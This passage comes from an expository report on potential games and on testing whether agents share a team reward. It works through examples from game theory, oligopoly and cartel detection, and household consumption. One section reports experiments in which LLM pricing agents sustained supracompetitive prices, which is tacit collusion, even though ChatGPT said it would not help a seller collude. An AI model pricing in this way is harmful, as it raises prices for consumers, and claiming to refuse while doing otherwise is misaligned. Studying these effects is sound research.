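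Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention that one agent can pay the other to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in our dilemma agent 1 defects and offers agent 2 a payment of 1 for cooperating, just enough to compensate agent 2. Agent 1 ends up with 5 − 1 = 4, compared with 1 from mutual defection. An agent with the reward P would not want agent 2 to cooperate even for free, since that would lower P from 3 to 2.

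Asking what agents would pay can even show that apparent teammates are opponents. Candogan and colleagues give a potential game in which one agent gains exactly what the other loses. Each has a good action and a bad one. If both choose the same action, each gets 0. If only one chooses the good action, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. P is the number of agents that choose the good action. Both agents choose it, as a team with the reward P would. But each would pay up to 1 to make the other choose the bad action, whereas a member of the team would pay up to 1 to prevent this.

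### A bonus for one agent

Suppose both agents are hunting hare, and an outsider offers only agent 1 a bonus of 4 for hunting stag, whatever agent 2 does. Under individual rewards, agent 1 would get 0 + 4 = 4 from hunting stag alone and 3 from hunting hare, so it switches. Agent 2 then gains by switching too, and both end up hunting stag. If the agents instead maximize the old P, agent 1 keeps hunting hare, because switching would lower P from 3 to 0.

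The team reward could instead be P plus any money that either agent receives. It would then be 5 when both hunt stag, 4 when only agent 1 does, 0 when only agent 2 does and 3 when both hunt hare. Agent 1 would switch, as it would under individual rewards. These four numbers are also an exact potential for the game with the bonus. Adding the bonus to P gives an exact potential whenever the bonus depends only on the recipient's own action, because it does not affect the other agent's comparisons.

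A bonus that depends on both actions can separate these hypotheses. Suppose agent 1 instead gets an extra 2 when both hunt stag, so it gets 6 there and agent 2 still gets 4. Monderer and Shapley's cycle test, starting from that outcome, now gives payoff changes of −3, +3, −3 and +1. These add up to −2, so the game no longer has an exact potential. Yildiz points out that checking such four-step loops is enough, even in larger games.

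The game still has a weighted potential. It is 2 when both agents hunt stag, 1 when only agent 1 does, 0 when only agent 2 does, and 3 when both hunt hare. When agent 1 switches, its payoff changes by 1.5 times as much as the potential. When agent 2 switches, its payoff changes by the same amount as the potential.

The hypotheses now differ in how confident each agent must be that its partner will hunt stag before it does so itself:

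| Hypothesis | Agent 1's threshold | Agent 2's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Team reward: the old P | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Team reward: P plus any money either agent receives | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under individual rewards, the bonus changes only agent 1's threshold, because agent 1 now earns 6q on average from hunting stag and still earns 3 from hunting hare. If the shared reward includes the bonus, it is 3 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 otherwise, so both thresholds fall to 1/2.

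Agent 2's behaviour helps show whether its reward is individual or team because agent 2 receives no bonus. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that agent 1 will hunt stag, it hunts hare if it has an individual reward and stag if it has a team reward that includes agent 1's money. The observer would have to know or control this belief, since the bonus also gives agent 2 a reason to expect agent 1 to hunt stag.

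The weighted potential gives the same thresholds as individual rewards, 1/2 and 3/4, so someone who adopted it as the team reward after seeing the choices could still claim that the agents share a reward.

### Repeated play

In a repeated game, an agent's choices can influence its partner's later ones. Suppose two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, with no fixed last round, and each sees the other's past choices. Each values a reward in the next round at δ times the same reward now. This discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, can represent impatience or the probability that another round takes place.

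Let each agent cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever. Under individual rewards, lasting cooperation brings 3 per round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. No harsher punishment could sustain cooperation between less patient agents, because an agent can always secure 1 per round by defecting.

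Under the team reward, each agent gets 0 in every round of mutual cooperation. An agent that always defects gets 2 in each round in which its partner cooperates and 3 in each round in which its partner defects. Since its partner cannot push its reward below 2, no threat can sustain lasting cooperation, however patient the agents are. A threat to defect forever would even encourage defection, because carrying it out would raise the defector's reward from 2 to 3 per round.

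A brief spell of cooperation would not rule out this team reward. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the agents plan to cooperate for one round and then defect forever, but restart the plan if one of them defects in the first round. Following the plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. An agent that defects immediately gets 2 and then restarts the plan in the next round, for a total of 2 + 0.9 × 27 = 26.3. Both would do better if they defected from the start, but neither can make this happen alone.

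Persistent defection is an equilibrium under both hypotheses, whatever the discount factor, so observing it does not settle which is correct. According to a group of results known as the folk theorem, patient agents with individual rewards can also sustain, in equilibrium, almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than 1 per round on average. Few patterns of play could therefore refute individual rewards, whereas lasting cooperation would refute the old P.

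If the agents in a repeated dilemma know which round is the last, neither hypothesis allows cooperation in equilibrium. As *Quantum repeated games revisited* (2011) explains, both agents defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. This reasoning can fail in a game with several equilibria, because agents can choose which equilibrium to play in the last round based on what happened earlier.

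The stag hunt has several equilibria, and repeating it a known number of times can produce behaviour that fits only the team reward. Suppose two agents play three rounds without discounting and always open with agent 1 hunting stag and agent 2 hunting hare. Under either reward, agent 1 could gain 3 in that round by hunting hare instead. It will therefore hunt stag only if doing so raises its total reward in the later rounds by at least 3.

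Under individual rewards, agent 1 can secure 3 in each later round by hunting hare and can never get more than 4. It can therefore lose at most 2 over the two later rounds, which is too little to keep it to the plan. Under the team reward, the agents can agree to hunt hare together in the later rounds if both keep to the plan, and stag together if either breaks it. An agent that breaks the plan then loses 2 in each later round, or 4 in total, which is enough to keep both agents to it.

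### Fitting another team reward afterwards

When a result contradicts P, a defender of the team hypothesis can reply that the agents share a different reward. For example, if two agents cooperate indefinitely in the dilemma, they might be maximising their total payoff. We can always construct a team reward that fits a single outcome by assigning 1 to whatever happened and 0 to everything else. But this would have worked for any other outcome too, so the fit is no evidence that the agents share a goal.

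A fixed team reward must also fit what the agents did before the conditions changed, which leaves much less freedom in choosing the reward. Suppose an observer has learned from simultaneous play that both stag hunters have a threshold of 3/4. Let k be the amount by which the shared reward falls if agent 1 switches from stag to hare while agent 2 hunts stag. The threshold then implies that the reward rises by 3k if agent 1 makes the same switch while agent 2 hunts hare. Let m and 3m be the corresponding amounts for agent 2. If both agents switch from stag to hare, the reward changes by −k + 3m when agent 1 switches first and by −m + 3k when agent 2 does. The two totals must be equal, so k equals m.

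The shared reward must therefore be P, up to a positive multiple and an added constant. With any such reward, an agent that moves first hunts hare. If agent 1 moves first and hunts stag because it expects agent 2 to copy it, no fixed team reward that depends only on the two actions can explain both this choice and the thresholds.

A similar argument applies to the dilemma. If single rounds have shown that each agent prefers to defect whatever its partner does, any shared reward that fits those choices must be lower for mutual cooperation than for every other outcome. An agent maximising that reward could always do better than lasting cooperation by defecting in every round, so the reward can't explain lasting cooperation. Total payoff would explain it, but a team that maximised total payoff would have cooperated in the single rounds too.

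A defender can't adopt the general rule of always using the current game's potential, because the stag hunt with turns has no exact potential. The rule did work for the fines in the dilemma and for the first bonus. In the game with turns, agent 2 chooses a plan, such as copying agent 1 or always hunting stag. Suppose agent 1 hunts stag and agent 2 plans to copy it. If agent 1 switches to hare, its payoff changes by −1. If agent 2 then switches to always hunting stag, its payoff changes by −3. Agent 1 then returns to stag, for a change of +1, and agent 2 returns to copying, which changes nothing because agent 1 is hunting stag. These changes add up to −3, but they would add up to zero if the game had an exact potential.

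The defender can still choose a separate team reward for each set of conditions, but then the reward for one set can't be used to predict behaviour in the next. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) found a similar problem in quantal response equilibrium, a general model of noisy choice that includes the logit rule. They proved that, even under strong restrictions on the errors, the model can fit any distribution of behaviour in any simultaneous-move game, so it is testable only with further assumptions.

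A defender who states in advance how the reward depends on money, the order of moves and the number of rounds can still be proved wrong. For example, the claim that the reward is P plus any money either agent receives would be false if agent 2's threshold stayed at 3/4 after the outsider promised agent 1 the extra 2.

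## Competing firms and cartels

In an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, firms usually earn more by restricting output together than by competing. A competition authority that sees high prices therefore has to ask whether the firms are each maximising their own profit or together maximising their joint profit. In the simplest model of competition, rivals also appear to maximise another function, called the potential, though none of them is trying to.

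### Quantity competition and its potential

In quantity competition, also called Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles where buyers take the whole output. Suppose demand is linear, so that price = a − bQ, where Q is total output. If firm i produces qᵢ at a cost of cᵢ(qᵢ), its payoff is its profit:

uᵢ = qᵢ(a − bQ) − cᵢ(qᵢ).

For two firms, a potential is

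P = a(q₁ + q₂) − b(q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂) − c₁(q₁) − c₂(q₂).

If firm 1 produces slightly more, its profit and P both change at the rate a − 2bq₁ − bq₂ minus its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. The nonstrategic term in firm 1's profit is the negative of the profit firm 2 would make from the same output if firm 1 produced nothing. With more firms, P contains one term for each pair of firms, proportional to the product of their outputs.

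Yildiz notes that quantity competition has an exact potential only if demand is linear. For some curved demand functions, *A Class of Best-Response Potential Games*, by Dragone, Lambertini and Palestini, constructs a weaker kind of potential, a function that each firm maximises when it chooses its best output given what the others produce.

Joint profit equals P − bq₁q₂. When firm 1 produces another unit, the price falls by b, so firm 1 loses about bq₁ on the units it already sells and firm 2 loses about bq₂. The change in P includes only firm 1's loss, while the change in joint profit includes both.

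In this example, a = 10, b = 1, and each firm's marginal cost is 2 plus its own output. The table compares these firms as rivals and as a cartel.

| | Output per firm | Price | P | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 2 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| Cartel | 1.6 | 6.80 | 15.36 | 12.80 |

If the rivals formed a cartel, joint profit would rise and P would fall.

### What an oligopoly appears to maximise

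A monopolist maximises profit, and a perfectly competitive industry behaves as if it maximised the total gains of buyers and sellers. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked whether an oligopoly also behaves as if it maximised some "fictitious" objective. She derived necessary and sufficient conditions for an oligopoly's Nash equilibria to be observationally equivalent to the solution of a single optimisation problem. Her results cover one-off games and games where firms' circumstances change over time.

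Slade also showed that equilibria that do not maximise the fictitious function are generically unstable, meaning unstable except in special borderline cases. For example, suppose that two firms face a price equal to 10 minus their total output. Each can produce at most 4 units, and its marginal cost starts at 7 and falls by 1.5 for each unit it produces. A firm's best output is then 6 minus twice its rival's output, but no less than 0 and no more than 4. If both produce 2, neither can gain by changing its output alone, so this is an equilibrium.

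Now suppose firm 2 produces 2.1 by mistake. Firm 1's best response is 1.8, and firm 2's best response to that is 2.4. Firm 1 then cuts its output to 1.2 and firm 2 raises its output to 3.6, and they continue until firm 1 produces nothing and firm 2 produces 4. P rises from 6 at the balanced equilibrium to 8 at the end. The balanced equilibrium is a saddle point of P because P falls if both firms expand or contract together, but rises if one expands while the other contracts.

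Firm 1's first response lifts P slightly above 6. Since every later improvement also raises P, the firms can't return to where they started. The same argument applies near any equilibrium that isn't a local maximum of a smooth potential. Dragone and colleagues proved that, for two firms in the class of games they studied, an equilibrium is stable exactly when their function is concave. An oligopoly that has stayed at the same outputs despite small disturbances is therefore probably at a peak of its potential, though another peak may be higher.

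We can calculate a cartel's objective, joint profit, from the firms' sales and costs, and it is money that somebody receives. To calculate the fictitious objective P, we also need the slope of the demand curve. Suppose the two rivals in the table each produce 2 and sell at a price of 6, but demand is now price = 14 − 2Q. Their joint profit is still 12, but P is 20 instead of 16. Anyone who treats P as the firms' shared goal must therefore either revise it when demand changes or specify in advance how it depends on a and b. In the second case, it predicts the same outputs as individual rewards.

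### Rotating the demand curve

An investigator who knows the firms' costs can easily distinguish the rivals from the cartel in the table, because their outputs differ. But investigators often don't know marginal costs, and a high price could reflect either high costs or collusion.

Suppose an investigator considers three explanations of a market with two firms:

- The firms take the price as given, and each has a marginal cost of 2 plus twice its own output. Each produces until its marginal cost equals the price, so price = 2 + Q.
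- The firms are rivals in quantities, and each has a marginal cost of 2 plus its own output. Each produces until price − bqᵢ = 2 + qᵢ. Since each makes half the output, price = 2 + (1 + b)Q/2.
- The firms form a cartel with a constant marginal cost of 2. It produces until price − bQ = 2, so price = 2 + bQ.

When b = 1, all three explanations give price = 2 + Q. If a = 10, the firms sell 4 units at a price of 6, and if a = 12, they sell 5 at a price of 7. An investigator therefore couldn't tell which explanation is right, however many changes in a they observed.

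Now suppose that a rises to 14 and b to 2. The demand curve rotates around the old outcome: it is steeper, but buyers would still take 4 units at a price of 6.

| Explanation | Output before | Price before | Output after | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-takers | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Rivals in quantities | 4 | 6 | 3.43 | 7.14 |
| Cartel | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

Steeper demand makes it more profitable to hold back output, since each unit withheld raises the price more. A cartel considers all of this gain, a rival firm considers only the gain on its own sales, and a price-taker considers none of it.

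*The oligopoly solution concept is identified* (Bresnahan, 1982) showed that this works generally when demand and marginal cost are linear. Investigators need one variable that shifts demand and another that changes how strongly buyers respond to price, such as the price of a substitute.

Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, extended the result to other demand and cost functions. They describe conduct by a number θ in the equation

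price + θQ × (slope of demand) = marginal cost,

where θ is 0 for price-takers and 1 for firms that maximise joint profit. Two quantity-setting rivals have θ = 1/2 in our example. Apart from one special case, Matsumura and Otani proved that data on prices and quantities fail to identify θ and marginal cost exactly when demand changes only in its slope or only in its intercept. This corrected a theorem from 1982 by Lawrence Lau, which economists had taken to be the general condition.

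A change in the slope b alone isn't enough to rule out a cartel when the investigator doesn't know the costs. If a stays at 10 and b rises to 2, the rivals produce 2.29 and the cartel 2. But a second cartel, with marginal cost 2(Q − 1)/3, would produce exactly as much as the rivals for every b below 5. If a also changes, so that a is 14 and b is 2, this second cartel produces 3.14 and the rivals 3.43.

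### Testing the conduct of real firms

Without any information about demand or costs, investigators can never rule out collusion. Carvajal, Deb and colleagues, in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, consider an investigator who sees only the price and each firm's output on several occasions. Any such figures could come from a cartel whose members all have the same very small, constant marginal cost. The investigator can fit a separate demand curve to each occasion, chosen so that the observed total output is the most profitable. The division of output among the members doesn't matter, because it doesn't affect the cartel's costs.

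The same data can refute quantity competition. Suppose firm 1 first produces 20 and firm 2 produces 15, and later firm 1 produces 15 and firm 2 produces 16. Carvajal and colleagues assume that each firm's cost function stays the same and that its marginal cost never falls as it produces more. In a Cournot equilibrium, the firm with the larger output must have the lower marginal cost, so firm 1's is lower at first. Firm 1 then cuts its output and firm 2 expands, so firm 1's marginal cost can't have risen and firm 2's can't have fallen, which means firm 1's is still lower. But firm 1 now produces less than firm 2, so equilibrium would require its marginal cost to be higher.

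Carvajal and colleagues applied their test to oil-producing countries inside and outside the OPEC cartel and clearly rejected quantity competition under these assumptions. When they relaxed the assumption about marginal costs, the results were mixed. Collusion would have been consistent with any data, so even a clear rejection would not be evidence of a cartel in particular.

Most tests of conduct use more information. Investigators estimate demand, work out the markup over cost that each model of conduct implies, and subtract it from the price to get an implied marginal cost. They then check whether this cost moves with instruments, which are variables that should affect markups but not the firm's own costs, such as the number of products its rivals sell. If it does, the model's markup is probably wrong.

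*Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) compares two ways of using this information. The Anderson–Rubin test evaluates each model separately, and with a large sample it rejected every model, since none was exactly right. The Rivers–Vuong test compares how well two models fit, so it can favour one even if both are partly wrong. But its results depend on the strength of the instruments. The test could distinguish the models with instruments based on numbers of products, but an investigator who used only instruments based on rivals' costs would have learned little about conduct.

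*An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework* (Hong, Kim and Kim, 2025) tests for collusion without estimating demand and supply. It compares two regressions that predict prices from product characteristics. One treats suspected partners' products as those of rivals, and the other treats them as the firm's own, as a cartel would. In simulated markets, the test detected collusion at least as well as existing methods. Like the Rivers–Vuong test, on which it builds, it can only select from the models an investigator includes.

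### Language models as sellers

Firms increasingly let software set their prices. Researchers can know a pricing agent's instructions, and can rerun the same market with one thing changed.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods. Each agent set a price every period, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It also wrote plans and insights for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and did not know the demand function or that their competitor was a computer program.

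The instructions told each agent to maximise its own user's long-run profit, so the stated rewards were individual. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

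With a marginal cost of 1, the one-round Nash equilibrium price was 1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit was 1.92. Agents charged more than 1.47 under both versions of the instructions. Those told about undercutting charged 1.69 on average in the last 50 periods. Those reminded about profitability charged substantially more, sometimes above 1.92, and made close to the maximum joint profit. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with the profitability instructions and a newer model, GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average.

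To explain the high prices, Fish and colleagues first looked at the agents' written plans. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset the runs to early periods, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its insights. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the markup at the joint-profit price. Replacing the plans with a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

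The agents also responded to each other's prices. For every dollar a rival changed its price, an agent with the profitability instructions moved its own price about 10 cents in the same direction in the next period. An agent with the undercutting instructions moved its price about 2 cents.

These results are consistent with agents that each want their own profit and expect a price cut to provoke retaliation. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such agents can sustain an outcome that is good for both without having a shared reward. But agents that wanted to maximise joint profit would also avoid price wars, so the experiment with the plans doesn't rule out a shared goal. The experiment does show that what the agents wrote affected their prices, though deleting the insights may account for some of the change.

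### Do high prices show a common aim?

If the agents' reward were joint profit, they should charge high prices even if they didn't care about future rounds. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open-source model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead the agents were told to look. They also varied which agents could see their competitors' past prices and how many agents there were.

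| Agents | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The result for two short-sighted agents is evidence against a fixed goal of joint profit, since raising prices together would have increased joint profit in every round. We would expect this result if patient agents keep prices high because they care about how their rivals will respond later. The lower prices with unequal data also fit this explanation, since an agent can't reliably punish a price cut it doesn't see. Keppo and colleagues caution that their experiments do not identify the mechanism inside the models.

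Instructions about patience don't always have this effect. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents with the undercutting instructions that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only slightly, from 1.689 to 1.685. These agents mentioned price wars more often than agents without the added wording. The researchers speculate that the wording made them pay more attention to the future, even though it told them to value it less.

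How a firm deploys a model can matter as much as the objective it gives the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a price every period after seeing the full price history could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents saw summaries of past results and chose a probability for each possible price only every 25 or 50 periods. Against copies of themselves, these agents' prices moved towards the competitive level.

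Bichler and colleagues also tested simpler learning algorithms, most of which ended up near the competitive price. One exception was UCB, which favours prices that have earned well or that it has seldom tried. On a scale from 0 at marginal cost to 1 at the highest allowed price, two UCB sellers stayed at about 0.93. Each could see the other's price, but UCB learns only from its own profits, so neither was following a rule of punishing price cuts.

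High prices can therefore arise without a shared reward or a threat. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes algorithms that learn collusive strategies, such as tit-for-tat, from those that make statistical mistakes. An algorithm can make these mistakes because it has data only on the profit from the price it charged, and so estimates wrongly what other prices would have earned. Two algorithms that learn at the same time can also make correlated errors, which other researchers have called "spontaneous coupling".

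Researchers often look for threats by forcing one algorithm to cut its price and watching what happens. The response looks like punishment if the rival cuts its price too, prices later recover, and the first cut proves unprofitable. But according to earlier work discussed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), algorithms can show this pattern even if their strategies are not an equilibrium and contain no scheme of rewards and punishments. A systematic test would have to check every way one seller could deviate. Researchers have done this by enumeration for sellers with two possible prices, but with fifteen prices there are far too many cases to check.

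### Parallel conduct in law

Competition cases usually depend on whether firms made an agreement, which avoids the question of what the firms are trying to maximise. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers alleged that regional companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy were not enough for the case to proceed. The customers needed to allege facts that suggested an agreement, since each company might have stayed out for its own reasons.

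Under this rule, the prohibition does not cover most of the pricing agents described above. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that coordination without communication is generally lawful, and so are high prices set by algorithms that never communicate. The firms may not know that their algorithms are coordinating. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not, although agents based on the same family of models had charged high prices in their experiments.

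The legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington has proposed that the law should identify collusion by looking for strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. *Learning to Charge More* presents a model in which algorithms can keep prices high for ever without punishment, so a test for punishment could miss them. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) criticises the law's focus on overt communication, because algorithms can coordinate through the market itself. It also argues against banning all exchange of information between algorithms.

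Another proposal is to audit the data that a seller's algorithm collects and check whether its prices were plausibly good responses to the market. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that this test can identify sellers whose algorithms have learned collusive strategies or make statistical mistakes. A regulator could then act against either kind of seller without having to show that the sellers shared a goal.

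## Households that pool or divide their money

A spending survey can record what a couple bought and how much each partner earned, but not what either wanted. The partners may have the same preferences. They may also have different ones, and either bargain over the household's money or each spend their own.

### One buyer or several

In the unitary model, a household buys as if it were one person, which makes it a single controller. It maximises a single utility function, which gives the payoff from each set of purchases, within its total income. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, mention the objection that economists normally explain what a group does by what its members want.

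Pierre-André Chiappori introduced the main alternative, the collective model, in 1988. Each partner has their own utility function, and the model assumes only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that neither partner could gain without the other losing. The household then acts as if it maximised u₁ + μu₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the partners' utilities and the weight μ represents the second partner's power. In a third, noncooperative model, each partner spends their own money as a best response to what the other buys.

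The unitary model predicts that a couple's purchases depend on their total income but not on which partner receives it, which is called income pooling. In the collective model, the recipient can matter, because a partner who brings in more money may gain power. Suppose the couple maximizes the first partner's utility plus μ times the second's, and each partner's utility is the logarithm of the money spent on them. If μ is 1, the second partner gets half of the money. If a change in the law raises μ to 1.5, that partner gets 60%.

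The unitary model also predicts a symmetry in how a household responds to prices. If the household is compensated for its lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of tea must change its purchases of bread by as much as the same rise in the price of bread changes its purchases of tea. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2010), in *Revealed preference analysis of noncooperative household consumption*, note that studies of real households have often rejected this symmetry. The collective model permits departures from it, but in a two-person household they can arise only through changes in one number, the weight μ.

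At any moment, u₁ + μu₂ is a team reward for the household. But if an economist may choose a new μ for each observation, the reward is recalculated whenever conditions change. Rahul Deb, whose tests we discuss next, calls this assumption "somewhat ad hoc". If an economist stated in advance how μ depends on each partner's income, the prediction would be easier to disprove.

### What purchases reveal

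Economists can test these models without assuming a formula for anyone's utility. As Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017) explain in *General revealed preference theory*, the claim that a buyer maximises utility means only that some suitable utility function exists. Nobody could refute the claim by ruling out candidate functions one at a time, because there are infinitely many. Revealed preference theory instead gives conditions that the purchases must meet if the claim is true.

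*Interdependent Preferences, Potential Games and Household Consumption* (Deb, 2008) gives an example with two people, two goods and two observations. The numbers in each pair below refer to the first and second goods, in that order.

| | Prices | Person 1 buys | Person 2 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First observation | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Second observation | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the first observation, person 1 spends 2 on one unit of the second good, (0, 1). One unit of the first good, (1, 0), would have cost only 1 and left money over, so if more is always better, person 1 must strictly prefer (0, 1) to (1, 0). In the second observation, person 1 spends 2 on (1, 0) when (0, 1) would have cost only 1. This implies the opposite strict preference, so no stable preferences fit both choices.

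Even if what person 1 wants depends on what person 2 buys, that can't explain the reversal, because person 2 buys the same bundle both times.

The general condition for a single buyer is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If a buyer chose bundle A when B was affordable, or a chain of such choices leads from A to B, GARP requires that the buyer never choose B when A is strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat's 1967 work led to the result that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function exactly when it satisfies GARP.

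Deb proved that when people care about each other's purchases, the data fit a Nash equilibrium if and only if each person satisfies GARP across the observations in which everyone else bought the same things. This requirement is so weak that the data in the table would have met it if person 2 had bought even a slightly different bundle the second time.

### When a team reward fits too

Deb also proved that with only two observations, any purchases that fit a Nash equilibrium also fit a potential game. Any purchases that rule out a team reward would then rule out individual rewards as well.

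Four observations can refute the team reward without refuting individual rewards. In the following example, person 1 buys one unit of tea or coffee each time, and person 2 buys one unit of bread or rice.

| Observation | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of bread | Price of rice | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | tea, bread |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | coffee, bread |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | coffee, rice |
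| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | tea, rice |

In observation 2, person 1 passes over cheaper tea to buy coffee while person 2 has bread. In observation 4, person 1 passes over cheaper coffee to buy tea while person 2 has rice. These choices are consistent if person 1 prefers coffee when there is bread and tea when there is rice. Person 2's choices are also consistent, with a preference for bread when there is tea and rice when there is coffee.

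A potential would have to rise from tea and bread to coffee and bread, then to coffee and rice, then to tea and rice, and then again on the return to tea and bread. This is impossible because tea and bread can have only one value. Matching pennies has the same kind of cycle, and in both cases even an ordinal potential can't exist. Individual rewards therefore fit all four observations, but no fixed team reward does.

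### Concave potentials

In *A testable model of consumption with externalities* (Deb, 2009), Deb obtains a stronger test by requiring the potential to be concave, as in the example of the two diners. The purchases fit such a potential exactly when we can find numbers V and λ that satisfy

Vₛ ≤ Vₜ + Σᵢ λᵢₜ pₜ · (xᵢₛ − xᵢₜ)

for every pair of observations s and t. Here Vₜ is the value of the potential at observation t, pₜ is the list of prices, and xᵢₜ is what person i bought. The product pₜ · (xᵢₛ − xᵢₜ) is how much more person i's purchases from observation s would have cost at the prices of observation t. The multiplier λᵢₜ, which must be positive, is the rate at which the potential would rise if person i had a little more money to spend. The symbol Σᵢ means that we add up the terms for all the people.

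The inequality holds because a concave function never rises above its tangent line. At an equilibrium, each person spends so that the slope of the potential equals the prices multiplied by that person's λ, so the right-hand side is the height of a tangent line. If the individual purchases are known, the inequalities are linear in V and λ, so a computer can check them efficiently.

Two people who want to match each other's purchases can fail this test. Suppose both receive a payoff equal to the product of their quantities of the first good plus the product of their quantities of the second. At prices (2, 1), each buys (1, 0), and at prices (1, 2), each buys (0, 1). Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither person gains from a good that the other lacks. But in each observation, both people could have bought the bundle they chose in the other observation for 1 less. The inequalities would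 require V to be lower in each observation than in the other, which is impossible.

These two people share a reward, but it isn't concave, so rejecting a concave potential does not rule out every team reward. A single controller with the same reward and all their money would do better. At prices (2, 1), it would spend the total of 4 on two units of the second good for each person, raising the payoff from 1 to 4.

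Passing the test isn't evidence of a shared goal either. If people have concave utilities and don't care about each other, the sum of their utilities is a concave potential, so they always pass. Rivals can also pass, as in Deb's example of two bankers who each get satisfaction from owning a larger share of the pair's suits and cars. One banker's new car makes the other worse off, but their choices fit a concave potential. To show that such a potential is enough to explain the data, Deb gives everyone the potential as their utility function.

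Deb applies this test between households, treating each household as one agent whose members have common goals. A household's purchases can affect its neighbours, as when families try to match each other's spending. One reason for this choice is that surveys more often record what a household bought than which member consumed it.

### One purse or two

The same inequalities show how a couple with a shared reward would differ if they also had a common purse. With separate purses, each partner has their own multiplier, because an extra pound may do more for the shared reward in one partner's hands. With a common purse, the couple would move money to wherever it does most good, until the multipliers were equal. The condition then becomes

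Vₛ ≤ Vₜ + λₜ pₜ · (Xₛ − Xₜ),

where X is the household's total purchases. This is Afriat's condition for a single buyer, so the household's totals must satisfy GARP.

An example that Deb uses for another purpose separates the two cases:

| | Prices | Person 1 buys | Person 2 buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observation | (1, 2) | (2, 6), costing 14 | (1, 0), costing 1 | (3, 6), costing 15 |
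| Second observation | (2, 1) | (6, 2), costing 14 | (0, 1), costing 1 | (6, 3), costing 15 |

At each observation's prices, the other observation's total would have cost only 12. If the two people pool their money, there is one multiplier, and the potential V would have to fall by at least 3λ from the first observation to the second and again from the second to the first, which is impossible. If they keep separate purses, V can be 2 in the first observation and 1 in the second, with multipliers of 1/4 both times for person 1, and 1 and then 3 for person 2. A shared concave reward therefore fits these purchases only if the two people don't pool their money.

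A household's purchases can rule out the joint hypothesis that the partners share a reward and pool their money. If they do, the partners may have different rewards, or they may share a reward but be unable or unwilling to transfer money to each other.

### Pooling without a common purse

A couple can also appear to pool their money when they have separate rewards and keep their money separate. Suppose each partner has an income of 60 and divides it between private spending and shared heating. Each partner's utility is the logarithm of their own private spending plus the logarithm of the couple's total spending on heating. In equilibrium, each spends 40 privately and 20 on heating, for a heating total of 40.

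If 10 of income moves from the first partner to the second, the first contributes 10 less to heating and the second 10 more. Each partner still spends 40 privately and heating stays at 40, as the unitary model predicts. Economists call this local income pooling.

One potential for this game is the sum of the logarithms of each partner's private spending and of spending on heating. A single controller with that reward and a budget of 120 would also spend 40 on each partner and 40 on heating. Welfare counts heating twice, because both partners benefit from it, so a couple that maximised welfare would spend 60 on heating and 30 on each partner.

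A larger transfer of income between the partners reveals that they keep their money separate. If the incomes are 30 and 90, the first partner spends all 30 privately and contributes nothing to heating, while the second spends 45 privately and 45 on heating. The controller would still allocate 40 to each partner's private spending and 40 to heating.

Cherchye and colleagues tested whether real couples' spending fits an efficient or a noncooperative model. In an efficient household, the amounts the two partners would pay for one more unit of a shared good add up to its price. In a noncooperative household, the higher of the two amounts equals the price. They applied both conditions to 148 Russian couples, with eight years of data per couple between 1994 and 2003, treating wood fuel, gas and rent as shared and 18 other kinds of goods as private.

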